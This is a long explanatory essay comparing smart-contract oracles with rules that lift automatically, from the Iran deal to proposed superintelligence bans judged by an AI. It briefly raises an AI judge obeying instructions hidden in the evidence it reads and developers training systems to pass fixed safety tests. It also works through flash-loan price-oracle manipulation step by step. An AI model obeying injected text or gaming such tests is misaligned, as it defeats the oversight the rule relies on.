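# The oracle problem in smart contracts and AI rules that relax automatically

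## Smart contracts, oracles and rules that relax automatically

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money or changes permissions when a condition in its code is met. For example, a farmer and an insurer might put money into a contract that pays the farmer if too little rain falls. The program can't measure rainfall or look up a reading itself, so it relies on an outside service, called an oracle, to supply the figure. Anyone can check that the program ran correctly on the figure it received, but there is no equivalent way to check that the figure was true. This is the oracle problem, and thieves have exploited it to steal large sums.

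A rule about AI could have the same structure. Some proposals would ban dangerous kinds of AI until someone shows that they are safe, and a legislature could write such a ban to lift when an AI model classifies them as safe, without a further decision by an official. Smart contracts have triggered consequences in this way for more than ten years, and many of the failures are well documented.

### Blockchains and the programs on them

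A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, explains that in normal operation nobody can change a transaction after the network has published it, which is the property that matters most here. Each computer, or node, can hold its own copy of the ledger and check new entries against the rules. Vitalik Buterin's *Ethereum Whitepaper* (2014) treats the ledger as a "state" and the rules as a function that takes the current state and a transaction and returns either a new state or an error. If Alice and Bob have $50 each and Alice sends Bob $20, the function returns $30 for Alice and $70 for Bob. If she tries to send $70, it returns an error and the nodes reject the transfer. Nodes group transactions into blocks, and each block refers to the one before it, so anyone who wants to rewrite an old entry has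 to remake every later block while competing with the rest of the network.

The idea of a smart contract is older than blockchains. Nick Szabo (1994), in *Smart Contracts*, defined one as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract", and hoped it would reduce the costs of fraud and enforcement and the need for trusted middlemen. Szabo (1997), in *The Idea of Smart Contracts*, called the vending machine its primitive ancestor. The machine takes coins and dispenses goods at the displayed price, and its lock is good enough as long as the cash inside is worth less than the trouble of breaking in. His other example was a car bought on credit. If the owner stops paying, control of the keys passes to the bank, and the final payment permanently ends the bank's access. He added that the program would need exceptions, so that it didn't disable the car while it was doing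 75 on the freeway.

Szabo had no shared ledger to run any of this on. Bitcoin supplied one in 2009, with a deliberately limited scripting language. Ethereum launched in 2015 and let anyone publish a program of almost any kind. A contract on Ethereum is an account controlled by code. It has a balance and some storage, and its code runs whenever someone sends the account a transaction.

A smart contract runs "by itself" only after someone outside has set it off. In *SoK*, a 2021 survey of decentralised finance (financial services that run on smart contracts), Werner, Perez and colleagues point out that a contract cannot start a transaction, so designers usually offer a reward to people who do, known as keepers. After that, the contract needs no one's consent. The law professor Eliza Mik doubts even the name in her 2022 article *Smart Contracts*. She argues that most of these programs transfer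 cryptocurrency or run the back end of an application, and that whether any of them is a contract in law depends on the jurisdiction.

### Why the contract needs an oracle

When a transaction calls a contract, every node runs the contract's code, and all of them must get the same result because no central authority decides what the ledger contains. *Oracles*, a page by Collins in Ethereum's developer documentation, gives a simple example: if node A gets 3 and node B gets 7, the network no longer agrees. This could happen if contracts were able to open a web page with the current price of ether, Ethereum's currency. Nodes would run the code at slightly different times and get different prices, and some might find the page down. A computer that joined the network years later and checked the whole record would have to run the old transactions again, and by then the page would show another price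 or be gone. Ethereum's designers therefore restricted contracts to data already on the ledger.

To get round the restriction, someone fetches the number and writes it into the ledger with an ordinary transaction, so that every node then reads the same value. NIST's glossary entry *Oracle* defines the term as any source of data from outside a blockchain that serves as input for a smart contract. Collins reproduces a small example in which a contract lists three approved addresses and publishes a request with a URL and the item to fetch. As soon as two of the three addresses send back identical text, the contract stores it as the agreed value, without checking whether it is correct.

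Buterin (2014) described the oracle problem before Ethereum existed. *SchellingCoin* points out that no term in a mathematical algorithm stands for the temperature in Berlin. Determining the temperature takes either human judgement or thermometers, and then human judgement about which thermometers to trust. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the phrase "oracle problem" seems to come from a Reddit post by a user called Dalovindj, who was thinking about gambling and crowdfunding on Bitcoin.

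Werner and colleagues give a formal version. In simplified notation, let C be the facts on the blockchain, W the facts outside it, and R the report on the blockchain about W. The designers intend some property P(C, W), such as "the farmer receives money if the rainfall was under the limit", but the program can only compute P(C, R). It works as intended when P(C, R) and P(C, W) agree, even if the report is slightly wrong. For example, if the limit is 200 mm, a reading of 151 mm when 150 mm fell does no harm. The program fails when P(C, R) and P(C, W) differ, whether by accident or through manipulation, and this can happen even if the code has no bugs.

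The main kinds of oracle are these:

- A market price feed publishes the price of an asset, which it draws from exchanges or from trades on the blockchain itself.
- A network of reporters has several operators submit the same fact, and software combines their answers, usually by median or majority. The operators often put down a deposit, and lose part of it if their answer strays from the rest.
- A sensor, such as a rain gauge or a thermometer, records a physical quantity, and software passes the reading on.
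- A human vote puts the question to a committee or to the holders of some token. It suits questions with no number to read off, such as who won an election.
- An AI model reads documents or news and returns a verdict. An AI judge is a model whose output decides whether a condition counts as met.

Several early oracle services and designs date from 2014. That January, Todd (2014), in *Reality Keys trusted oracle service*, told Bitcoin developers about a Tokyo start-up that would supply real-world facts for completing or cancelling bitcoin payments. The parties had to trust that one company. Buterin (2014), in *Ethereum and Oracles*, discussed a rival to Ethereum's design, in which a group of named entities would jointly control the money and run the contract's code. The word "oracle" had a broader meaning there than it usually does now.

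SchellingCoin, the proposal with the Berlin thermometer, was an early design for a network of reporters. Participants first submit a hash of their answer, which hides it, and reveal the answer in the next block, so that nobody can copy. The protocol then sorts the answers and rewards everyone between the 25th and the 75th percentile. The true value is the one answer on which strangers can easily converge, so each participant expects the others to give it and does best by giving it too. Buterin acknowledged that whoever controls more than half of the votes sets the median, and that someone with 49% could announce a false value in advance and win over others who fear missing the reward.

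SchellingCoin never launched, but Collins counts the price oracles of the lending system Maker among its descendants. These oracles take the median of prices from a group of feeds. Such schemes reward agreement with the other reporters, and Collins concedes that deposits do not stop operators from copying each other or following the majority without checking. Agreement is good evidence of truth only if the reporters check independently and nobody pays them to report something false.

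### Collateral and liquidation

Many of the costly oracle failures involve loans. A borrower on a blockchain may be known only by an address, and the lender is usually a contract that holds the pooled money of many depositors. The contract cannot check the borrower's income or sue for a debt, so the borrower hands over collateral, an asset that the contract keeps until the loan is repaid. In an over-collateralised loan, the collateral is worth more than the debt, which lets the lender recover the money and gives the borrower a reason to repay. Werner and colleagues put lending at about 54% of the total value locked in April 2022, the largest single use.

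Suppose a borrower deposits ether worth $1,500 and borrows $1,000 from a contract that requires collateral worth at least 120% of the debt. If ether falls by a fifth, the collateral is worth $1,200 and the loan is at its limit. If ether falls further, the loan can be liquidated, which means outsiders may pay off the debt and take the collateral at a discount. The contract has to offer the discount because the lenders are safe only if somebody repays the debt before the collateral is worth less than the loan.

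All of this depends on a price supplied by an oracle. A report that is too low exposes sound loans to liquidation. According to Werner and colleagues, an incidental deviation in the price that the exchange Coinbase reported for the token Dai triggered liquidations on the lending service Compound in November 2020, without any tampering. A report that is too high does more damage. If the oracle prices $1,500 worth of some token at $15,000, its owner can borrow $12,500 under the same 120% rule and never repay the loan, and the depositors bear the loss.

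Szabo's remark about the till applies to oracles. An oracle is safe against a rational thief only while the cost of corruption (what the thief must spend or risk to obtain a false or manufactured report) exceeds what the report is worth. The money that depends on a price feed can grow tenfold while the feed stays as easy to corrupt as before.

### Five places where a small contract can fail

Crop insurance is a good test case because it is simple. Buterin's white paper describes a farmer in Iowa whose contract pays out when rainfall is low. Such a contract might pay $20,000 if a named weather station records less than 200 mm of rain from June through August. The contract can go wrong at five points.

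1. The wording of the condition. The parties want cover against drought and write down a seasonal total. No rain falls until the middle of August, the maize dies, and two storms then bring 210 mm. The contract pays nothing, exactly as its code requires.
2. The world that the condition describes. An insurer with many such contracts pays for cloud seeding near the station and pushes the total from 195 mm to 205 mm. The rain is real and the gauge is right, but one party has manufactured the result. With weather this is expensive and may not work. With a thinly traded token, one large purchase can move the price.
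3. The source that records the world. Someone interferes with the gauge.
4. The judge that reads the source. The gauge loses power for two weeks and leaves blanks in the station's file. The oracle's software counts each blank as zero rain, and the farmer collects money in a wet year.
5. The execution that follows. The programmer writes the limit in millimetres while the oracle delivers tenths of a millimetre, so that 150 mm arrives as 1,500 and the farmer gets nothing. Werner and colleagues list mistakes of this sort, with units on different scales, among the common errors in contract code.

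According to the Department of Justice's *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017 so that a federal insurance programme, which used no smart contract, would pay them for dry weather. The livestock newspaper WLJ reported that Esch filled gauges with silicone, cut their wires and tipped over the buckets that collect the rain, while Jagers often hid a gauge in the town of Lamar under the blade of a disc plough. In 2024 the two men agreed to pay over $6.5 million. The insurance programme accepted the false readings, as a smart contract would have, but the government got money back because it had investigators and could identify the farmers.

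### Rules that relax automatically

Automatic relaxation means that a restriction ends or loosens once someone or something judges that a condition holds, without anyone having to decide anything further. In Szabo's car example, the bank loses its power over the keys once the last instalment is paid. This condition is easy to check if the payment is electronic, because the lock can then verify it directly.

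Suppose instead that a law forbids anyone to deploy AI systems above a certain capability level until they are safe, and appoints an AI judge to decide when they are. A developer submits evidence, and a favourable verdict lifts the ban for that system. This needs no blockchain, since a statute requiring a regulator to issue a licence whenever the model approves would have the same effect. Lifting the ban for a system that is not safe is a false release, and it could happen at any of the same five points.

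The rule is harder to word for safety than for rain. No instrument measures safety, so the drafters have to substitute something measurable, perhaps a maximum rate of harmful answers on a fixed list of tests. A system can meet that standard and still be dangerous in a way the tests don't cover. A developer could also train its system on the kind of test it will face, which is the counterpart of cloud seeding. The good results would be real, but they would no longer indicate much about how the system behaves elsewhere. The test records may come from the developer's own computers, where an employee could leave out bad runs or an intruder could alter them. The AI judge might misread a long technical file or follow instructions hidden in it. If the same company built both the judge and the system under examination, both may have the same blind spots.

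Execution can also go wrong. The permission might extend to a later version of the model that nobody examined, or the law might contain no way to restore the restriction. Even a prompt reversal could come too late if the developer had already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because no regulator can recall every copy. A wrong payment to the farmer costs the insurer at most $20,000, a sum the parties fixed in advance, but the harm from lifting a restriction by mistake has no such limit.

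Some of the failures that smart contracts have suffered may be specific to finance and not carry over to a ban of this kind. An attacker can buy enough of a token to move its price within seconds, but nobody can buy a system's safety that way. A regulator can also wait months before a verdict takes effect, while a lender with falling collateral has to act quickly. Other failures, such as a falsified record or a condition that omits something its authors meant to require, have little to do with money and could also affect a ban.

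## Rules that end when safety is certified: the Iran nuclear deal, the EU AI Act and proposed AI bans

Governments have written rules that loosen when an expert body reports that a condition holds, though no country has banned an AI system until an AI model finds it safe. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a well-documented example of such a rule. Its numbered clauses set out who had to establish what, who could object, and what would happen if nobody acted. The deal's first round of sanctions relief worked in nearly the same way as a smart contract, with inspectors and diplomats in place of an oracle and code.

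### How the Iran deal lifted sanctions

Under the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. In return, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU agreed to lift sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, checked that Iran kept to the limits. The clauses on timing are in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015, and in *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, which the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS) publishes.

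Iran had to act first. Annex V lists eleven groups of measures, which cover the heavy-water reactor at Arak, the enrichment plant at Fordow, centrifuges, the uranium stock and inspectors' access. Inspectors could check most of these by counting or looking. For example, Iran had to get rid of enriched uranium beyond 300 kilograms, and inspectors could weigh what remained.

In paragraph 5 of the resolution, the Council asked the IAEA to report as soon as it had verified these measures. In paragraph 7, it decided that seven earlier resolutions on Iran would terminate "upon receipt" of that report, with no further vote planned. Under Annex V, the EU was to adopt in advance a regulation ending its economic sanctions, and the US president was to issue waivers. Both would take effect only at the moment of verification. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)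 at a Glance* dates that moment to 16 January 2016, when the agency's report triggered relief from US, EU and UN sanctions together.

The deal had three more triggers:

| Step | What set it off | Who judged | Who could block it | What happened if nobody acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First relief (January 2016) | A report that Iran had taken the listed measures | IAEA | Nobody, short of a new Council resolution | Sanctions stayed |
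| Further easing, or "Transition Day" (October 2023) | Eight years, or an IAEA finding that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use, whichever came first | IAEA or the calendar | Any participating state, through snapback | The day arrived anyway |
| Return of sanctions, or "snapback" | A participating state's notice of "significant non-performance" | The state that gave notice | Nine of the Council's fifteen members, if no permanent member used its veto | Sanctions returned after 30 days |
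| End of the resolution (October 2025) | Ten years without snapback | The calendar | Any participating state, through snapback | All remaining provisions ended |

Transition Day could have come earlier if the IAEA had reached its "Broader Conclusion" that Iran's nuclear programme was peaceful. That is much harder to reach than a verdict on a list of measures, because the agency has to be satisfied about the whole country, including places Iran hasn't declared. It never reached that conclusion for Iran, so the easing fell due on 18 October 2023, after eight years, although nobody had established that the programme was peaceful.

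The relief due on Transition Day was also less automatic than the UN's part of the first relief, because even with a written trigger it depended on governments being willing to carry it out. Under Annex V, the EU was to end a further set of sanctions that day, while the United States had promised only to "seek such legislative action as may be appropriate". The EU and the UK kept their measures, citing Iran's breaches of the deal.

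The resolution also treated the Council's silence as consent on smaller matters. A joint commission of the participants reviewed requests to sell nuclear equipment to Iran, and its recommendations counted as approved unless the Council voted to reject them within five working days.

### Snapback

A Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, so Russia or China could have blocked a resolution to restore the sanctions. The drafters therefore made continued relief depend on a resolution. Once a participating state gave notice of a breach, the Council had 30 days to adopt one. Otherwise, the old sanctions applied again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. If no member put forward a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to do so, but the sanctions would return even if no vote took place. A single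 permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the draft.

Lifting the sanctions also required stronger proof than restoring them. Relief required a technical agency to verify specific facts, while restoring the sanctions required only that a participating state "believes" there is significant non-performance. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board, but neither could halt the process. The state that gave notice could halt it by telling the Council that the issue was resolved. The drafters evidently thought it worse to leave sanctions off wrongly than to restore them wrongly, and they limited the harm of a mistaken return by protecting contracts that firms had already signed with Iran.

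France, Germany and the UK started the procedure on 28 August 2025 with a *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025). On 19 September the Council voted on a draft that would have kept the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations account of the meeting). The draft needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later a second draft, to extend the relief, failed by the same vote (UN, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Six of the old resolutions came back into force at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, according to the ministers' second *Joint statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the UK* (2025). The UK government (2025) then reapplied sanctions to 121 people and organisations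 involved in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes.

The resolution and the right to restore sanctions under it would both have ended on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect. The three governments acted about seven weeks before that deadline, and the sanctions returned 21 days before it. They cited Iran's persistent breaches, and the approaching deadline probably affected when they acted. *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) called the procedure illegal and held that the resolution would end on 18 October as scheduled. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the rule was still in force, even though the text of the trigger was precise. The nodes of a blockchain would have settled that by running the code, but states had no equivalent, and each acted on its own reading.

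Snapback was possible because sanctions can be lifted and then reimposed. A bank that handled Iranian payments last month can stop next month. Reimposing sanctions had a drawback for the states, because Iran had given notice in 2015 that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. But the sanctions could still be restored in full, whereas a restriction on AI could not be if a developer had published the model's weights in the meantime, as in the last section's example.

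### The EU AI Act: a finding that gave way to a date

The European Union came close to writing a similar trigger into its AI law, but one that would have started rules instead of ending them. The AI Act of 2024 requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers, to manage risks, keep technical records and provide for human oversight. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but the technical standards for complying with them were late.

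In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, that would tie the start of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to its own decision that adequate support for compliance, including standards, was available. The duties would apply six months after that decision to stand-alone uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it to AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery. If the Commission made no such decision, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

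Here the finding would have switched a restriction on, so the rules would have stayed loose without one. The Commission would have made the finding, and it had itself requested the standards and was writing some of the guidance. Companies that would have to obey the duties also sit on the committees that draft the standards, and slow drafting would have postponed those duties. That doesn't mean anyone would have delayed on purpose, and the backstop dates limited how long the duties could be postponed.

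Parliament and the member states removed the finding and kept the dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amended law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the dates the Commission had proposed as backstops. The main argument for the change was legal certainty. Under the Commission's version, a firm planning its budget in early 2026 could not have known whether it had to comply within the year or in late 2027, and it might have had only six months' warning. The standards may still be unfinished when the fixed dates arrive, but nobody has to judge whether they are ready, so there is no such judgment to influence for gain.

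### The AI Nanny

Proposals to halt advanced AI face the same problem, because most of the bans are meant to end. Three of the better-known proposals are a 2011 essay, a 2025 public statement and a 2025 draft treaty. None would have an AI decide whether the next system is safe, and none would lift the ban automatically once a system was found safe. The essay comes closest, since it describes an AI that would enforce the ban and later hand over power.

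The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed building an AI somewhat smarter than people, roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, and giving it worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would protect humanity from dangerous technology while researchers worked out how to create much stronger AI safely. He published a longer article on the idea in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that doing great damage keeps getting cheaper, and that human regulators are too slow to keep up. He also thinks a guardian of limited intelligence would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Because he considers a permanent or very long limit on new technology undesirable, the guardian needs an end date.

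He supplies one by building it into the machine's goals. The guardian would be obliged to hand the world over to "a more intelligent AI within 200 years". It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or quickly raising its own intelligence, and a mandate to stop any technology that threatened its other aims. Goertzel admits that 200 is somewhat arbitrary. If researchers solved the problem after 20 years, he accepts that everyone would have to wait another 180, and he recommends patience. So he treats the term as fixed, although "within 200 years" seems to allow an early release. If nobody knows how to proceed safely when the 200 years are over, he suggests launching the guardian again, perhaps with a "more sophisticated condition for ceding control", which he doesn't specify.

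The release therefore depends on time, and the only requirement for the successor is greater intelligence. The guardian's goals don't include checking whether the successor is safe. They do include a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose, which could conflict with the handover. If a strong majority opposed the handover in year 200, the guardian would have instructions both to hand over control and not to, and Goertzel doesn't say which takes priority.

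A more basic difficulty is that someone has to build the successor. That takes research on AI stronger than the guardian, which the guardian exists to prevent. If it enforces the ban strictly, no successor will exist when its term ends. If it allows the research, it has to tell safe work from dangerous work throughout, and a mistake could produce the kind of system it was meant to hold back. Goertzel answers a related worry by arguing that the guardian would be much smarter than the people it watches, like an adult supervising a room full of chimps. This may hold for human researchers working by hand, but it holds less well once they have built an AI close to the guardian's level, and the successor's safety has to be tested at that level. The objection's force depends on how much people could learn about safe superintelligence from theory and weaker systems. If they could learn most of it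 that way, the guardian could permit the work and still do its job.

Goertzel accepts that the guardian might misinterpret its goals, including the goal of staying open to correction. He replies only "Oops" to the question of what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw just after launch, when nobody can undo it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many others. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

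These conditions could not work as a trigger, because the statement names no body to decide whether they are met and gives no way to measure either one. Scientists could be polled, but someone would first have to decide who counts as a scientist in the field, what share of them makes a broad consensus, and whether employees of AI companies should vote. Public support could be measured by a referendum, a series of opinion polls or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all. Leaving these questions open makes sense in a statement that seeks signatures from people with very different views, but anyone who turned it into law would have to settle them, and their choices would largely determine when the ban ended.

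The statement's second condition is public support, so the ban should stay if a system is safe but the public doesn't want it. An AI judge that examined only the technical evidence would not check this condition.

### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest text, a draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations), a limit a little below what some leading models of 2025 needed, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would also gather large clusters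 of AI chips into facilities that inspectors can visit, and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

They intend the halt to last "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous", and they expect that this could take decades. As possible conditions for lifting it they suggest:

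- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) with a record, over years, of solving its problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology;
- a single development project under global monitoring.

The paper adds that world leaders may also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power and other harms. These suggestions appear in its explanatory part, with a note that the details remain open to debate. The treaty articles contain no release condition, and Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration.

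Decisions rest with an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. They may also be its only members, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Proactive decisions and amendments need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body that runs the scheme day to day. Lifting the ban would therefore require both governments to agree. A country may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters when it left, and other states could still act against it, with force as a last resort, if it tried to build superintelligence.

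One restriction in the draft does end by itself. If delay would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body may tighten the training limits at once, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Because approval needs consensus, either country could end an emergency restriction by declining to agree. This protects the members against an overzealous official, but it also means that the measures most likely to be a response to new danger lapse by default.

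An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has a larger council of fifteen states, which decides most matters by majority. A developer who reports a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can go ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, such a run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, so a developer who gets no reply cannot go ahead. The earlier draft also lets an amendment pass if the council recommends it and no state objects within 90 days. In principle, the ban itself could end this way without every state having voted for it.

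A fixed numerical limit can also become looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would match one using about 80 times as much computation today, and the ban would permit far more dangerous systems without anyone having judged them safe. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and allows the technical body to lower the limits.

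The objection to the AI Nanny applies here too, in a weaker form. The suggested conditions for lifting the ban include a long record of success in aligning AI, but the treaty stops anyone from building the stronger systems needed to test the alignment methods. The draft does allow supervised exceptions above the limit for activities such as safety evaluations. A globally monitored project could also gather the evidence, but it is itself one of the conditions for lifting the ban, so it would presumably have to exist before the restrictions ended.

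### Rules that an AI interprets and enforces

None of these proposals lets an AI judge make the decision, but researchers have considered what that would make possible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI with human-level abilities would let an institution pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or disagree about what the founding text meant. An institution run by AI could keep exact copies of systems that understood the founders' intentions, consult them when the text didn't settle a case, and restore an earlier copy if a later one began to deviate.

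*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy them unchanged. It adds that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely, and that the constitution of a world government, which would have no rival states, could last for an extremely long time.

Such a system could also keep a promise to end something. A treaty might provide that the halt ends when certain conditions hold, and leave an AI to interpret those conditions decades later, after the officials who wrote them had retired or changed their minds. This would address one weakness of the small contracts in the last section, where the code applied a seasonal rainfall total to a drought it didn't fit. An AI that understood the clause's purpose could recognize the mismatch. But the outcome would then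 depend on the AI's interpretation, and an outsider may not be able to tell a sound interpretation from a corrupt one. Anyone can read a fixed threshold and check the result, even if the threshold is crude.

### The case for releasing a ban without its rulers' consent

An automatic release is useful because the people who run a ban may come to like it. Under a treaty such as MIRI's, two governments would oversee the world's large chip clusters, know who was training what, and decide which projects deserved an exception. Either government could use AI under an exemption while denying it to others. If scientists reported that the conditions for lifting the halt were met, it could answer that the record of success was too short or the consensus not broad enough, and conditions worded in those terms would let it repeat that objection for a long time.

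Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their plan could enable authoritarian rule by accepting that governments could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers, and by proposing narrow powers, transparency and control by several states. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because it might leave control of a superintelligence with between one and ten people. That argument is reasonable when the choice is between a ban and no ban, but it is weaker as a defence of a ban that has outlived its purpose, when the alternative would be an orderly release.

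AI enforcement would make this worry more serious. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct legal reform and give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls the agents, whether companies or authoritarian governments. Unpopular bans have often weakened because people broke them and police lost interest. A ban that machines enforce without exception wouldn't weaken this way, so it would matter more to write in an exit from the start.

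The Iran deal shows a second advantage, that an assured release can persuade a party to go first. Iran had to reduce its uranium stock and alter its facilities before any sanctions ended. If the relief had then required a vote, any permanent member of the Council could have vetoed it after Iran had made its concessions. Because the IAEA's report was enough to trigger the relief, Iran could take those steps with less fear of a veto. A country that is behind in AI might accept a halt more readily if the leading countries couldn't later use it to keep a permanent monopoly. Developers might also cooperate more with inspectors if good evidence reliably led to permission.

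The first of three main difficulties is control of the judge. Rulers who wanted to keep the ban could choose or train an AI that always found fault, and a developer who wanted the ban lifted could try to get one that never did. Automatic release takes the decision away from rulers only if they don't control the judge, but somebody has to select it, update it and supply it with evidence.

Another problem is that the ban may forbid the judge itself, since assessing a superintelligence well might require abilities close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues make this argument about plans to have AI solve the alignment problem. They argue that early systems may be too weak, and that stronger ones bring more of the danger they are supposed to remove. The argument applies almost as strongly to a system that only certifies the solution. But checking is often easier than solving, so a judge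 might need less ability than the researchers whose work it examined, particularly if they had to submit proofs or tests that it could verify step by step.

Finally, people who agree about everything else may still disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Keeping a ban ten years too long would delay medicines and growth, and might entrench the governments that run it, while lifting it by mistake even once could, on MIRI's view, kill everyone. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. Someone who shares that view should tolerate a good deal of abuse by rulers before letting an AI judge that might be wrong decide when to lift the ban. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely, and permanent rule by two governments quite likely, has much more reason to accept the risk of lifting it by mistake.

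## bZx and Mango Markets: moving the price a contract reads

The inspectors in Iran reported on centrifuges and uranium stocks, which no government can create or remove in a few minutes. Most blockchain oracles report market prices, which reflect recent trades, so anyone with enough money can change them by trading. Thieves used this method to take money from the lending service bZx in February 2020 and from the trading platform Mango Markets in October 2022. The trades that moved the prices were real, so nobody forged any data in either case.

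### How an automated exchange sets its price

A stock exchange matches buyers with sellers, but many blockchain exchanges, including Uniswap, the best known, let people trade with a pool. Depositors put two assets into a contract, which swaps one for the other with anybody, at a rate that depends on how much of each it holds. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (Xiong, Liu and Li, 2026) gives the most common rule as x × y = k, where x and y are the amounts of the two assets and k is a constant. When a trader pays in one asset, the pool pays out enough of the other to keep the product the same.

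For example, a pool that charges no fees might hold 1,000 ether (ETH) and 1,000,000 of another token. The product of the two amounts is one billion, and the quoted price of a token is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.001 ETH. A buyer then pays in 1,000 ETH. The pool now holds 2,000 ETH, so it must keep 500,000 tokens to hold the product at one billion, and the buyer receives the other 500,000. The buyer has paid an average of 0.002 ETH per token, twice the quoted price. The new quote is 2,000 ÷ 500,000, or 0.004 ETH, four times the old one. In general, a purchase that multiplies the pool's ether by some factor multiplies the price by the square of that factor.

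Suppose a lending contract uses this quote as its oracle and lends up to 75% of the value of any collateral. The buyer deposits the 500,000 tokens, which were worth 500 ETH at the old price. The contract values them at 2,000 ETH and lends the buyer 1,500 ETH. The buyer never repays the loan and keeps the 1,500 ETH, after spending 1,000.

The lender paid out 1,500 ETH and holds tokens worth 500 ETH, so it has lost 1,000 ETH. The attacker gains 500 ETH of that. The other 500 ETH stays in the pool, whose contents, valued at the old price, rose from 2,000 ETH to 2,500 ETH with the purchase. That money goes to the pool's depositors or to whoever trades with the pool next. A buyer who pledges everything they have bought profits once the quote has risen by about 78%, whatever the pool's size.

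An attacker who already owns some of the tokens can do better. Suppose they start with 500,000 tokens, worth 500 ETH. They buy another 500,000 from the pool for 1,000 ETH, pledge their original tokens, and borrow 1,500 ETH at the inflated price. Then they sell the new tokens back to the pool. If nobody else trades in between, they recover the 1,000 ETH minus fees, which come to about 3 ETH at a typical 0.3% per trade. Their profit is close to 1,000 ETH.

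The attack isn't much more expensive in a deeper pool, but the attacker briefly needs more money. To quadruple the price in a pool with 100,000 ETH, they would need another 100,000 ETH. Until 2020, this protected many lenders because few people had that much money to spare.

### Flash loans

A flash loan removes the requirement. A transaction on Ethereum either takes effect completely or has no effect at all, so a lending contract can lend any amount it holds without collateral, on condition that the borrower returns it before the same transaction ends. If the money isn't back by then, the transaction fails and the ledger looks as if the loan never happened. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, point out that the lender runs no risk of default, apart from bugs in the code, so it has no reason to ask who the borrower is or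 to lend less than its whole pool.

The lending service Aave began advertising flash loans in January 2020. It charged a 0.09% fee, and by September its pool held more than a billion dollars. Qin and colleagues counted 5,616 Aave flash loans between 8 January and 20 September. Most of them interacted with lending services and exchanges, and the main uses were liquidation and arbitrage (buying an asset where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive). On 31 July, for example, someone borrowed about $2 million, swapped one dollar-linked token for another in one pool, swapped back in a second pool, repaid the loan and kept about $16,000. Such trades bring prices on different exchanges closer together, which makes those prices better evidence of an asset's market value.

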